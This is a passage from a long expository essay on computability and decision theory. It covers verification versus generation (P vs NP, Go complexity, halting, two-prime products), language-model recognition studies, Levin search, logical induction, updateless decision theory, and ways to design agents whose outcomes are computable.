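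If P = NP, finding a solution is fast whenever checking one is. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) says that any method of checking gives a method of finding, because we can try candidates until one passes. It is not known whether we can avoid this search in general.

John D. Cook (2024) gives an example from cryptography in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*. He multiplies two 1,000-digit primes and asks someone else to recover them from the product. Checking an answer takes a split second, but finding one is practically impossible. This difficulty, too, is known only for existing algorithms, since nobody has proved that a fast one doesn't exist.

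### Scoring a Go board and winning on it

The first commenter's example was Go, in which two players take turns placing black and white stones on the points of a grid. A player who completely surrounds a group of enemy stones captures and removes it. Demaine and Hearn, in *Algorithmic Combinatorial Game Theory*, describe two ways of scoring. Under area counting, a player's score is the number of their stones on the board plus the number of empty points they surround. Under territory counting, it is the number of empty points they surround plus the number of stones they have captured. A program can compute either score by going over the board a few times. For example, if Black has 184 of the 361 points on a full-sized board under area counting and White has 177, Black is ahead by 7.

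*GO is Polynomial-Space Hard* (Lichtenstein and Sipser, 1980) uses Go rules under which the players remove all dead stones before scoring. A stone is dead if the opponent could eventually surround it whatever its owner did, so scoring the board requires knowing something about how play could continue. In practice, players usually agree about which stones are dead, or play on until those stones are gone.

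Deciding who can force a win from an unfinished Go position is much harder than scoring a finished game. A huge table could in principle store every answer for the standard board, so the theorems are about boards of n × n points. Lichtenstein and Sipser proved that the problem on these boards is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem a program can solve using a polynomial amount of memory.

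They started from logical formulas of the form "there is an a such that, for every b, there is a c such that …". These resemble games, where a player needs a move that leaves a good answer to every reply. For any such formula, they built a Go position in which an enormous white group is almost surrounded. Its only way out leads into a network of corridors, where each junction lets one of the players choose the direction. White tries to reach a safe group, and Black tries to cut White off. The white group is so large that its survival decides the game, and Black can capture it exactly when the formula is true.

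A fast method for a PSPACE-hard problem would imply P = NP, so this result makes a fast method unlikely but doesn't exclude it. In 1983, J. M. Robson excluded it using kos, which are positions where each player could keep recapturing a single stone forever. Every version of Go prevents this, either with the basic rule, which forbids taking the stone straight back, or with the "superko" rule, which forbids repeating any earlier position. Robson proved that under Japanese rules the problem is EXPTIME-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems that a program can solve in exponential time. Demaine and Hearn note that this is one of the few true lower bounds of its kind, because it implies that every algorithm needs exponential time in the worst case.

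| Version of the problem | How hard it is to decide who can force a win |
|---|---|
| Japanese rules, with kos | EXPTIME-complete |
| Superko rule | PSPACE-hard, and solvable with exponential memory |
| Positions that involve no kos | PSPACE-hard |
| Endgames made up of separate small areas | PSPACE-hard |

The last row comes from *Go Endgames Are PSPACE-Hard* (Wolfe, 2002), which also reports Robson's conjecture that Go with the superko rule is as hard as any problem solvable with exponential memory. In a 2018 mailing-list discussion, *Paper "Complexity of Go" by Robson*, the computer scientist John Tromp described the problem as still open for Chinese rules. *Go Complexities* likewise warns that the common statement "Go is EXPTIME-complete" refers to Japanese rules. It also claims that Atari-Go, or first-capture Go, is PSPACE-complete. Its co-author Abdallah Saffidine wrote in the 2018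 discussion that the paper's proof about this variant was flawed, but he was confident that someone could repair it.

These theorems are about deciding who can win, but a player needs to find a move. The two tasks are closely related. If we could quickly decide who wins from any position, we could try each legal move and choose one that leaves us winning. Conversely, suppose a fast program could win from every winning position. We could then find out who wins from a position by having the program play both sides. The game might last exponentially many moves, but we would need only enough memory for the current position and a move counter. An EXPTIME-complete problem would then need only polynomial memory, which most researchers think is impossible.

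The commenter was right about Go as a general problem. The theorems don't establish how hard the game is from the empty 19 × 19 board, and Lichtenstein and Sipser explicitly make no claim about play from an empty board. The theorems also don't rule out good play. Programs have beaten the best professionals since 2016 without being able to prove which player can force a win.

### Wentworth's counterexample

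John Wentworth argues in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* that checking a solution is not always easier than finding one. He thinks that people who have spent a lot of time on P and NP get the opposite intuition from problems in NP, such as solving equations or guessing passwords. But NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so he argues that these examples show at most that checking is easier than finding among problems where checking is easy.

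His example outside NP is the property "this program halts". Anyone can write a program that halts, such as one that prints 1, but no program can correctly determine for every program whether it halts.

One commenter thought that this compared making an easy case with judging a borderline one. If the task is to make a pile of sand more than 6 inches tall, we can make one of 12 inches. If someone else brings us a pile of 6.0000001 inches, judging it takes very precise instruments and a definition of "tall", but we can ask for a taller pile instead. Similarly, if we ask for a program that halts and receive one that searches for a contradiction in arithmetic, we can send it back.

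Others objected that, in the theory of NP, checking means checking a certificate, which Wentworth's programmer doesn't supply. The programmer could state how many steps the program takes to halt, and we could check this by running it for that many steps. One person went further and argued that, if we may choose what counts as a certificate, checking never has to be harder than finding. Suppose an algorithm A finds a certificate whenever there is one. We can define a new system in which every certificate is blank and the checker runs A, so checking takes as long as finding did.

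Another commenter wanted to make the two tasks symmetrical by requiring the generator to produce every program that halts, if the checker must handle every program. The commenter was not quite right that this is also impossible, because a program can list all the halting programs. But the list never ends, so a program that hasn't appeared yet might still appear later.

Wentworth replied that the difficulty comes from having to be right about every possible input, which matters most when someone is trying to deceive us. Asking for another pile of sand doesn't help much if the supplier is looking for piles that will fool us.

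### Products of two primes

The halting example doesn't show that something easy to make can itself be hard to judge, because the programs people find easy to write are usually easy to check as well. A commenter on Wentworth's post suggested a better example. Suppose an agent values a whole number at 1 if it is the product of exactly two primes, and at 0 otherwise. Then 15 (3 × 5) is worth 1, while 17 and 30 (2 × 3 × 5) are worth 0.

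The agent can easily make a valuable number with 2,000 digits. It picks random odd numbers of 1,000 digits and runs a fast primality test on each until it finds a prime. About one in 2,300 whole numbers of this size is prime, so testing only odd numbers takes about 1,150 attempts on average. The agent then finds a second prime the same way and multiplies the two. It knows that the result is worth 1 without having computed U for it.

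Suppose a stranger offers the agent another number with 2,000 digits. The agent can reject the number if it is prime or divisible by 30. If it is not prime and has no small factors, it may have two prime factors or three, and nobody knows a fast way to tell. Nobody has proved that the agent would have to factor the number, though the commenter thought so. Unlike the halting problem, this problem is computable, because the agent could try every possible divisor if it had enough time.

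The product is the same kind of number as in John D. Cook's example, where finding the factors was hard and checking them was easy. Here the agent only has to make a product, which is easy, but judging a product that someone else made is hard.

### One's own outcomes and other people's

The agent can judge its own number instantly if it remembers the two primes. More generally, an agent that judges only things it made itself can use its knowledge of how it made them. One of Wentworth's commenters describes how this works for any fast method of generating things. If the method is deterministic, the judge can rerun it and check whether the output matches. If the method uses N random bits, a judge who knows them needs only one run, while a judge who doesn't may have to try up to 2^N possibilities. Deciding whether the method could have produced a given output is therefore always in NP, with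 the random bits as the certificate.

| What the agent wants | Making one | Judging an arbitrary one | Judging one with a record of how it was made |
|---|---|---|---|
| A guest list that meets the conditions | No method known that is always fast | Fast | Fast |
| A program that halts | Trivial | Impossible in general | Run it for the recorded number of steps |
| A product of exactly two primes | Fast | No fast method known | Fast, using the two primes |

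With the record, the agent doesn't need to compute U, though U itself is no easier to compute, because it takes only the outcome as input. An agent that chooses among its own plans can consider only those whose outcomes it can judge, and all it loses is any better plans it had to ignore. An agent that buys things or delegates work can't do this, because other people decide what it has to judge.

It can still refuse whatever it doesn't understand. That works if good offers are common and most suppliers are honest. Wentworth's commenters discussed software as a case where those conditions might not hold. Telling whether a large piece of code has a security hole is very hard, since the attacker needs only one hole and the defender has to examine everything. One commenter pointed out that a claim that a particular hole exists is usually easy to check, so a second expert or program could look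 for holes and report them. Another replied that fixing each reported hole never shows that there are none left. One example is enough to prove that a hole exists, but the claim that none exists covers every possible input.

Wentworth thinks this dispute matters for whether people can safely delegate work to AI systems. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, he guesses that the AI researcher Paul Christiano thinks solutions are generally easy to verify, and says that this would make delegation fundamentally viable. The two-primes example shows that some solutions are hard to verify even when nobody is dishonest. How common such cases are in ordinary work is an empirical question.

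### Do people know what they want?

The first commenter also thought that people are much better at knowing what they want than at knowing how to get it, though not very good at either. Everyday experience offers some support. A commenter on Wentworth's post noted that reviewing a paper is easier than writing one, and that investigators often catch fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort it took to commit.

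Wentworth answered that reviewers don't have to catch every mistake. He expected that almost nobody would feel competent to review if missing a mistake meant a death sentence. The commenter replied that nobody would be competent to write papers under that rule either. Wentworth also suspected that people tend to outsource tasks whose results are easy to check. If so, our experience of judging other people's work makes judging look easier than it is.

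Research on affective forecasting, the prediction of one's own feelings, raises a different doubt. Daniel Gilbert and colleagues reported in 1998 that assistant professors expected a tenure decision to affect their happiness for years. But among former assistant professors, those who had received tenure were not clearly happier than those who hadn't. The study compared different people, so it can't show directly how wrong any one person's forecast was.

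In an experiment that Daniel Kahneman and colleagues published in 1993, 32 participants experienced two outcomes before choosing between them. In one trial, they held a hand in painfully cold water, at 14 °C, for 60 seconds. In the other, they held the other hand in 14 °C water for 60 seconds, then kept it there for 30 more while the water slowly warmed to 15 °C, which most still found painful. They then chose which trial to repeat, and about 69% chose the longer one, although it contained all the pain of the shorter one and more.

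Finding an action was easy here, since the participants only had to name a trial. If they wanted as little pain as possible, most of them judged wrongly, even though they had just been through both options. But they may have cared about how the experience ended, in which case they made no mistake. The experiment can't show which they wanted, and it tests memory more than forecasting.

The tenure study has a similar ambiguity. People who overestimate how much tenure will please them have misjudged an outcome if the outcome is just "getting tenure", but if it includes how they will feel, they have judged it correctly and predicted it wrongly. Neither study compares judging an outcome with finding an action that produces it, so the commenter could still be right that finding the action is harder. But both studies undermine the idea that judging is easy for people, especially when they have never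 experienced the outcome.

### Language models

Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) made the comparison more directly with language models in *The Future of Facts*. They taught eight open models from four families 25 invented facts in each of six subjects, such as the name of a cure for an invented disease. Each fact appeared in ten differently worded sentences, and the models never saw the test questions during training. All the models learned to recognise a correct answer before they could produce it. When training continued on unrelated facts, they lost the ability to produce correct answers before the ability to recognise them.

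The same pattern appeared in commercial models answering questions about real events. When asked for the final scores of basketball games from around 2013, OpenAI's GPT 5.4, on a low reasoning setting, gave the right score 50% of the time. When shown a score, it accepted correct ones 80% of the time and rejected false ones 88% of the time, an average of 84%. Guessing explains some of this difference, because a random yes or no is right half the time and a random score almost never is. A model that could judge 68% of the scores correctly without guessing, and guessed on the rest, would also average 84%, so the fairer comparison is closer to 68% against 50%.

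Recognition wasn't always reliable. When Davidson and colleagues trained a model on a new answer to replace an old one, it produced the new answer but still accepted the old one. They also tested only single facts that a model can recall without reasoning, and they didn't let the models look anything up.

In *Can Language Models Falsify?*, Sinha, Goel and colleagues (2025) found the opposite in programming. They collected 324 incorrect solutions to competition problems and, for each one, asked models to find an input that makes it fail. OpenAI's o3-mini on its high setting, the best model on most of the tests, succeeded for fewer than 9% of the solutions in the main tests. Giving it a correct solution for comparison raised this only to 9.3%. Yet its competition rating implied it could solve about 48% of the same problems from scratch.

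That comparison exaggerates the gap. Sinha and colleagues inferred the 48% from a rating instead of having the model solve the problems, and they chose mistakes that were hard to find. They preferred solutions that had passed all the official tests before another competitor found an input on which they failed, and removed those that failed on randomly generated inputs. The models also date from late 2024 and early 2025, and much stronger ones have appeared since.

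The two studies require different kinds of judgment. A basketball score is a single short claim, and the model only has to accept or reject it. A program is correct only if it works on every permitted input, so showing that it is wrong means searching a huge set of inputs for one on which it fails. Once such an input is found, anyone can confirm the failure by running the program and comparing its output with that of a correct solution.

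## How can an agent choose when it can only estimate outcomes?

An agent that can't compute the value of its options still has to choose one. It can run some programs before it commits, estimate what other programs would do, or compare two actions only by how they differ. Whether this falls short of rational choice depends on whether expected utility is treated as a standard for assessing choices or a procedure for making them.

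### A standard or a procedure

The philosopher James Joyce takes the expected utility hypothesis to be a standard for choices. In a passage that Lopez-Wild quotes, he calls it "a theory of 'right-making characteristics' rather than a guide to rational deliberation". On his view, an agent doesn't have to calculate anything, or even have a concept of utility. It is enough that someone who knew the agent's preferences could represent them as maximising expected utility. Similarly, in economics, Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage held that people behave as if they compared expected utilities, and that the only test of this hypothesis is whether it predicts choices accurately enough.

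The same distinction exists in ethics. Act utilitarians hold that the right act is the one with the best consequences, and critics object that nobody can work out all the consequences of an act. Eugene Bales replied in 1971 that an account of what makes acts right doesn't also have to be a method for identifying right acts.

This means an agent doesn't have to calculate, but the right choices are no easier to reach. In the earlier choice between "Print 1" and "Run T, then print 2", one option is better for each T, but no program can tell which one in every case. So any computable agent, whether it calculates or follows habits, will get some choices of this kind wrong or never make them.

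Lopez-Wild mentions a weaker standard, which Herbert Simon called satisficing. The agent sets a level of expected utility that is good enough and accepts any option that reaches it. An agent that can simulate its options can often meet this standard just by searching.

### Running every program by turns

An agent that searches through infinitely many programs needs a schedule that gives each of them unlimited time. *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (Hutter, 2002) describes a simple one that Ming Li and Paul Vitányi proposed. Program 1 runs at every second step, program 2 at every second remaining step, program 3 at every second step remaining after that, and so on, which gives the order 1, 2, 1, 3, 1, 2, 1, 4, …. Program k gets one step in every 2^k, so if it halts after t steps, the agent sees its output within 2^k × t steps. For a program that halts after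 1,000 steps, the wait is about a million steps if it is program 10 and about 10^33 steps if it is program 100.

Suppose the agent will accept any program worth more than some threshold c, and never halting is worth at most c. Then the search finds an acceptable program if one exists. Such a program must halt, and once it has printed its output, the agent can estimate the output's utility closely enough to confirm that it is above c.

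The search can fail if never halting is worth more than the threshold. Suppose never halting is worth 1/2, the output 0 is worth nothing, and the threshold is 1/4. Then a program of the form "Run T, then print 0" is acceptable exactly when T never halts, which running the program for any finite time cannot confirm.

If the agent continues past the threshold, it can keep the best program it has found so far. But as with the five programs at the start, the agent can't rule out a better one by searching alone unless its current program already has the highest possible utility.

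### Levin's universal search

The schedule above depends heavily on the order of the list. In 1973, Leonid Levin described a search that instead divides the time among programs according to their length. It applies to problems where candidate answers are quick to check, such as the guest list with 400 conditions. A program of l bits gets a share 2^(−l) of the total time, and the search stops when a program prints an answer that passes the check. The shares add up to at most 1 if no program's code is the beginning of another's.

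If some program of l bits solves the problem in t steps, including the time to check its answer, then the search takes at most 2^l × t steps. A 20-bit solver that needs 1,000 steps therefore costs at most

2^20 × 1,000 ≈ 1.05 × 10^9 steps,

which takes about a second at a billion steps per second. A 50-bit solver that needs the same 1,000 steps could take 36 years.

The bound holds for every program that solves the problem, so the search benefits from whichever program has the best combination of length and speed. A program ten bits longer than another gives a better bound if it is more than about a thousand times faster. The agent doesn't have to know which program gives the best bound, or that such a program exists.

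For any one solver, the factor 2^l stays the same as the problems get larger. So if there is an undiscovered fast method for the guest-list problem, Levin's search already finds a suitable list, whenever there is one, in at most a constant multiple of that method's time. The constant may be far too large for this to be useful. In *The Program-Enumeration Bottleneck in Average-Case Complexity Theory*, Trevisan (2010) studied whether the exponential dependence on program length could be made polynomial. A search that achieved this for every problem in NP would show that P = NP, because whenever a suitable guest list exists, some solver just prints it, and that solver is only slightly longer than the list. A polynomial penalty for length would therefore make every such search fast.

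Hutter avoids the multiplicative factor with an algorithm that also searches through proofs. It looks for programs that provably compute a given function within a stated time limit, and spends 80% of its own time running the one with the lowest limit found so far. It takes at most five times the limit for any such program, plus some additive terms. But one of those terms grows exponentially with the length of the proof, and exceeds 10^300 steps for a proof of 1,000 bits.

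Schmidhuber's *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* (2004) extended Levin's method to a series of problems, so that later searches can reuse earlier solutions. If a solver takes 50 bits to write from scratch but only 20 bits with the help of earlier programs, reusing them reduces the search time by a factor of about a billion.

All these methods rely on recognising a correct answer, so Levin's search doesn't suit an agent that can only find out how good an action is by taking it. Hutter gives reinforcement learning as an example of a problem that doesn't have the form Levin's search requires. If the agent has to choose while its candidate programs are still running, it needs estimates of what they will do.

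### A market in mathematical claims

Ordinary probability theory can't supply these estimates, because it doesn't allow uncertainty about logical facts. If A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, that fact follows from 1 + 1 = 2, so a perfectly consistent agent must be as sure of the digit as it is that 1 + 1 = 2, even if it has never calculated it. The same is true of whether a program halts.

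Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, proposed a way to have reasonable probabilities for such claims before settling them. They imagine a market in which each mathematical sentence has its own share, which pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The price on day n is the agent's probability on that day. The market has three other parts:

- **Theorems.** A program publishes a growing list of theorems. On day n, for example, it might list everything that a given set of axioms proves in at most n characters.
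- **Traders.** A trader has a rule for how many shares to buy or sell each day at the current prices. A program must be able to write out the rule for day n in a time that is polynomial in n.
- **Plausible worlds.** These are the ways of calling every sentence true or false that respect "and", "or" and "not" and agree with the theorems published so far.

A trader exploits the market if it can make unlimited gains at limited risk, meaning that its net worth across all plausible worlds and all days has a lower limit but no upper limit. A logical inductor is a computable sequence of prices that no such trader can exploit.

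For example, a logical inductor can't keep the price of "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever. If it did, a trader could buy one share a day. If the theorem is proved on day 30, the trader has risked at most $15. Every share it buys after that is certain to be worth $1, so it gains 50 cents a day forever.

A trader can also profit from sentences that are never settled. Suppose the axioms prove "A or B" but neither A nor B, and a share of A costs 20 cents and a share of B costs 30 cents. A trader who buys ten of each pays $5. Once "A or B" is on the list of theorems, the twenty shares are together worth at least $10 in every plausible world.

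### How to set the prices

A program can calculate unexploitable prices by anticipating what the traders will do. Garrabrant and colleagues construct it in three steps:

1. List all the traders. Give each one a series of budgets, and scale down its trades whenever they could cost more than the budget.
2. Combine them into a single trader, with smaller weights for traders further down the list and for larger budgets. Any trader that could exploit the market would make the combined trader exploit it too.
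3. On each day n, find prices at which the combined trader can gain at most 2^(−n) dollars in any world. Its total gains then stay below $1, so it can't exploit the market, and neither can any trader on the list.

The third step requires prices at which trade nearly stops. To show that such prices exist, Garrabrant and colleagues start with any set of prices. They add to each price the number of shares the trader would buy, or subtract the number it would sell, and keep the result between 0 and 1. A theorem of L. E. J. Brouwer implies that this adjustment leaves at least one set of prices unchanged. At those prices the trader buys only shares that cost $1 and sells only shares that cost nothing, so it can't gain anything. A program can find fractions close enough to these prices by trying one set of fractions after another.

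Brouwer's theorem requires the traders' orders to change continuously with the prices. Otherwise there might be no suitable price for a sentence such as "This sentence costs less than 50 cents today". A trader that bought below 50 cents and sold at 50 cents or more would profit at any price. If its orders change continuously from buying to selling, there is a price at which it doesn't trade. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the prices of a daily series of such sentences converge to 50 cents.

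Inductors often price the instances of a pattern accurately long before those instances can be proved. Suppose a fast program writes out one theorem for each day, and the proofs get longer so quickly that theorem n won't be published until long after day n. The price of theorem n on day n still converges to $1 as n grows. If there is no efficient way to predict the digits of π, the price of "the nth digit of π is a 7" on day n converges to 10 cents.

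### Estimating what a program is worth

The first commenter in the 2020 exchange suggested that a logical inductor could estimate the utility of each program's outcome. The utility function U would be computable and would assign a value from 0 to 1 to every output and to never halting. The inductor would revise its estimate for each program every day, and the agent could stop at any time and choose the program with the highest estimate.

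Garrabrant and colleagues estimate a value X from prices by dividing the range from 0 to 1 into k equal parts and averaging the probabilities that X exceeds each of 0, 1/k, 2/k, …, (k − 1)/k. For example, "Run T, then print 2" is worth 3/4 if T halts and 0 otherwise. If k is 4, the price of "T halts" is 0.4, and the inductor has already learned how the value depends on T, then the four probabilities are 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 and 0. Their average is 0.3, which equals the usual expected value, 0.4 × 3/4.

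If T halts, the record of its run is a proof that it halts, so the price of "T halts" converges to 1 and the estimate converges to the correct value, 3/4. If the axioms prove that T never halts, the estimate converges to 0, which is also correct.

The estimate can converge to the wrong value if T never halts but the axioms don't prove this. An example is the 748-state machine that searches for a contradiction in Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, if those axioms are consistent and the inductor relies on them alone. Suppose the price of "this machine halts" fell towards 0. A trader could buy one share for at most 50 cents when the price fell below 1/2, another for at most 25 cents when it fell below 1/4, and so on, risking at most $1 in total. No theorem would ever rule out that the machine halts, so in some plausible worlds every share would pay $1, and the trader's possible gains would have no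 limit. The price therefore converges to some number above 0.

Suppose this limit is 0.2 and the agent gets 1 if the machine halts and 0 if it doesn't. The estimate converges to 0.2, but the machine is worth 0 because it never halts. If the agent could have 0.1 for certain instead, it would keep choosing the machine, and neither running it for longer nor proving more theorems from the same axioms would correct the mistake. Adding the axiom that set theory is consistent would settle this case, but by Gödel's theorem the new axioms would leave other machines unsettled.

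The agent would reach the right limit in every case if it used the simpler method from the halting examples, which is to assume that a program will never halt unless it has already halted.

| What T does | Limit if the agent assumes T won't halt until it does | Limit if the agent uses a logical inductor |
|---|---|---|
| Halts | Correct | Correct |
| Never halts, and the axioms prove it | Correct | Correct |
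| Never halts, but the axioms don't prove it | Correct | Can be wrong |

The commenter described what inductors achieve as stronger than limit-computability. That is true of how they learn patterns, but their estimates don't always converge to the correct values. The simple method is worse before it converges, because it gives the same estimate for a program that will obviously halt in an hour as for an endless loop. If a fast program can generate a series of programs that all halt, an inductor eventually assigns a high probability to each new one halting, even if it would take far too long to run.

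Garrabrant and colleagues explain that no computable method can avoid such errors completely. "T never halts" is a general claim, because it covers every step of T's run. No computable method can make its probability for every true general claim approach 1 as it checks more cases while also keeping its probabilities for all sentences logically consistent in the limit. The simple method escapes this result only because it assigns no probabilities to more complicated sentences.

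The errors disappear if delay makes halting less valuable. If halting at step t is worth 2^(−t), as in the earlier example about ties, the estimate for a T that never halts must converge to 0, even if the axioms don't prove that T never halts. More generally, an inductor learns to assign low probability to a non-halting program halting within any computable time limit. The wrong limits come from outcomes that stay valuable however late they arrive. Such outcomes also made utility functions discontinuous in the button examples.

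The logical induction criterion alone doesn't guarantee that the agent's estimates are good on any particular day, including the day it stops and chooses. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a sequence of prices that meets the criterion still meets it after we change all the prices on finitely many days, however badly. Choosing the highest estimate from infinitely many programs makes this worse, because every estimate could converge to the right value while a different program was overrated each day. If the agent chooses from a fixed, finite list of programs that all halt, its choices eventually come arbitrarily close to the best.

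Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm impractical. It converges slowly, uses resources inefficiently, and cannot focus its computation on the claims that matter for a decision. A shorter account of the work, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), presents it as a partial solution.

### Updateless decision theory

Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), published seven years before *Logical Induction*, described an agent that needs this kind of estimate. According to the *Timeline of decision theory*, the post set out the first version of updateless decision theory, later called UDT1.

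Dai's agent is a program S. It receives an input X, which contains its memories and perceptions, and must return an output Y. The world is another program, which runs S as a subroutine. The agent's choice of Y affects every program that runs S on X, as well as programs that contain a different subroutine whose outputs always match those of S.

The agent has a list of programs P₁, P₂, … that the world might be. Its utility function U is defined on their execution histories E₁, E₂, …, the complete records of what happens when the programs run. For each possible output Y, a component that Dai calls "mathematical intuition" assigns a probability to each combination of histories. The agent returns the Y with the highest expected utility. U still assigns utilities to outcomes, and the mathematical intuition replaces eval.

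Dai applies this to a problem called counterfactual mugging. The agent has $100, and a predictor tosses a coin. If the coin lands heads, the predictor asks for the $100. If it lands tails, the predictor gives the agent $10,000 only if it predicts that the agent would have paid after heads. *Updateless Decision Theory* explains that agents that follow either of the two most common decision theories refuse to pay when asked, although beforehand they would have seen the value of agreeing.

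Suppose the mathematical intuition assigns probability r to the predictor expecting payment if the agent's program pays, and probability s if the program refuses. Utility is the number of dollars the agent ends up with.

- Paying is worth 1/2 × 0 + 1/2 × (100 + 10,000r) = 50 + 5,000r.
- Refusing is worth 1/2 × 100 + 1/2 × (100 + 10,000s) = 100 + 5,000s.

The agent should pay if r exceeds s by more than 0.01. It can get these two probabilities only by working out how the predictor's program responds to the agent's.

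Dai doesn't explain how to do this. Dai treats uncertainty about logic as an open problem and assumes the agent has a subroutine that deals with it. Dai also leaves open how to translate preferences about the physical world into preferences about programs, and considers expected utility a temporary placeholder. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, states a later version, UDT1.1, in which the agent chooses a complete mapping from inputs to outputs. In this version, the mathematical intuition is a function M(f, E), which gives the probability of the histories E if the agent's algorithm carries out the mapping f. McAllister notes that it isn't clear how much of the programs' source code the intuition can examine, because Dai doesn't say precisely how it works.

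A logical inductor could supply some of the missing probabilities, but the agent also has to ask what would happen if S returned something it doesn't actually return. If S is deterministic and returns "pay", then "S returns 'refuse'" is false, and anything follows from a false mathematical claim. Garrabrant and colleagues define conditional probabilities using their prices, but once the price of "S returns 'refuse'" is 0, every sentence has probability 1 conditional on it, including both "the agent ends up with $100" and its negation. They discuss questions about impossible cases but don't claim to have solved them.

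The utility function U may also be hard to compute. If a program on the list never stops, its history is infinite, and U must be continuous to be computable. A utility function that depends on whether something ever happens in such a program isn't continuous, so an agent with that utility function must estimate both U and eval.

*Understanding Functional Decision Theory as Program Search* (2026) describes a closely related theory without a mathematical intuition. Given a computable model of the environment, the agent searches through all possible policy programs and picks the one that finishes with the highest utility. This makes clear how the agent's policy affects other programs that contain it. But taken literally, the search has the same limitation as running every program by turns, because a policy that hasn't finished might still do better. The agent could complete the search if the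 policies' length and running time were limited.

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) studies when several versions of updateless agents would keep their properties over time. It considers agents that maximise expected utility, because earlier work on agents that must prove their actions acceptable ran into serious logical obstacles.

### Looking a few moves ahead

Game-playing programs replace mathematical intuition with a limited search ahead and a learned estimate of how good the resulting positions are. In the simplest version, the program assumes its opponent will choose the reply that is worst for the program.

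| Our move | Opponent's reply | Estimated chance of winning | Value of our move |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | c | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| a | d | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| b | e | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| b | f | 0.55 | 0.55 |

The program chooses b. It hasn't followed any line of play to the end of the game, so each number in the third column stands in for a value of U∘eval that the program can't calculate.

AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go professional Lee Sedol in 2016, used a neural network to make such estimates. Its developers trained the network on 30 million positions from games the program had played against itself, and on the result of each game. The network learned to predict who would win if programs like AlphaGo played on, which may differ from who could win with perfect play. When choosing a move, AlphaGo also examined promising continuations in more depth and averaged the results instead of considering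 only the worst reply.

In the simple version, if every estimate is within 0.03 of the true value, then so is the value calculated for each of our moves, because taking the lowest or highest of several numbers can't increase the largest error. The chosen move is therefore at most 0.06 worse than the best one. But we have no practical way to check that all the estimates are this accurate, because that would require solving the positions. A low average error doesn't guarantee a good choice, since one badly overrated position can determine which move is chosen.

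An opponent can look for such positions. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes a program trained to beat KataGo, which plays Go better than any human. The program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo by leading it into unusual positions that it misjudged, but lost to human amateurs.

Go also has an advantage over many decisions because every game ends and a program can tell who won. Suppose we trained a network to predict whether programs halt, and labeled each training example by running the program for a million steps. The labels would be correct for programs that halted, but the programs still running would include some that never halt and some that halt later. The network could learn to predict whether a program halts within a million steps, which is a different question from whether it ever halts.

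### Comparing actions without computing U

One commenter on Demski's post argued that people usually choose without evaluating U. A general can't calculate the probability of winning a war from everything the general knows, but can still tell that some actions make victory more likely. The head of a company compares the costs and benefits of a decision using a rough idea of the value of each, without tracing every later effect on profits. Someone who sees a $100 bill on the ground can pick it up without planning how to spend it.

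This works partly because whatever two actions have in common cancels out. Suppose an agent will receive 100 units of utility if program T halts, regardless of what the agent does, and can also choose between 5 extra units and 3. No program can calculate the total value of either option for every T, but the agent can tell that the first is always better by 2 without knowing anything about T. The agent can't compare "Print 1" and "Run T, then print 2" this way, because T affects only the second.

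Demski agreed that people don't seem to reason by evaluating complete outcomes, but thought the example of the company left open whether U has to be computable. A rough idea of what something is worth is a kind of learned estimate, like AlphaGo's. Systems that learn such estimates need feedback, and someone or something must at some point compute U to provide it. One could therefore still assume that U has to be computable for completely specified outcomes, even if the agent never evaluates one while making a decision. The assumption isn't needed for an agent with Jeffrey–Bolker preferences, which values propositions directly, but such an agent would still have to learn those values somehow.

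Another commenter asked why rough methods work so well when people know that their models are wrong. A third suggested that an agent can optimise for things that are only usually decidable. There may be no program that can determine who won a war from every possible state of the world, since some states would be too strange to classify. But if the agent expects with very high probability to be able to tell who won, it can ignore the strange cases.

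This argument is easy to make exact for bounded utilities. If utilities are between 0 and 1 and there is a 0.001 probability that the agent can't classify the outcome, then ignoring those cases changes an action's expected utility by at most 0.001. But the agent needs a reason to believe that the probability is so low. In Kosoy's example of a button controlled by a random program, no program can calculate, for every margin of error, how long to wait until the probability of a later push falls below that margin.

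## Can an agent be designed so that its outcomes are computable?

Rice's theorem rules out a method that works for every program, but a designer doesn't need one, because they can decide which programs the agent may run, how long they may run, and what the utility function takes as input. Some of these restrictions make outcomes computable, but the agent then ignores some outcomes or loses some options.

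### Deadlines

The simplest restriction is to define the outcome of a program as its state after t steps, for some fixed t. Eval is then total computable, because we can run any program for t steps and copy its state. "Still running" is one of the possible states. If U is a computable function of the state, U∘eval is computable too.

The agent's utility no longer depends on anything that happens after step t. Suppose the agent manages a forest and its utility is the money it has earned by step t.

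| Plan | Earned by year 5 | Earned by year 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Fell every tree in the first year | 100 | 100 |
| Fell a few trees every year | 75 | 150 |

The agent cuts down the whole forest if the deadline is in year 5, but prefers the other plan if the deadline is in year 10. No deadline is late enough for every choice, because for any deadline t, some program waits until just after step t and then prints 100.

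A deadline that moves forward with the agent can be worse than a fixed one. The value of pushing the earlier button rises towards 1 with each day of waiting, but the agent gets 0 if it never pushes it. On day 1, an agent that looks at days 1 to 10 plans to push on day 10. On day 2 it also considers day 11, which is better, so it plans to push then instead. It postpones the push every day and ends up with 0. With a fixed deadline on day 10, it would have pushed the button that day and received 0.999.

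If the deadline is late, the outcome also takes a long time to compute. A standard theorem of complexity theory implies that no general method of predicting a program's result after t steps is much faster than running the program for t steps.

### Languages in which every program halts

Instead of interrupting programs, the designer can use a programming language in which all of them halt. One such language allows arithmetic, "if", and loops of the form "repeat n times", with n fixed before the loop begins. It has no "repeat until" and no functions that call themselves. A program in this language can search up to a million, but it can't search without limit as programs D and E do.

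Every language of this kind leaves out some total computable function. Suppose that a program can list all the language's programs that turn one whole number into another, as p₀, p₁, p₂ and so on, and that we have an interpreter that can run any of them. Define

d(n) = pₙ(n) + 1.

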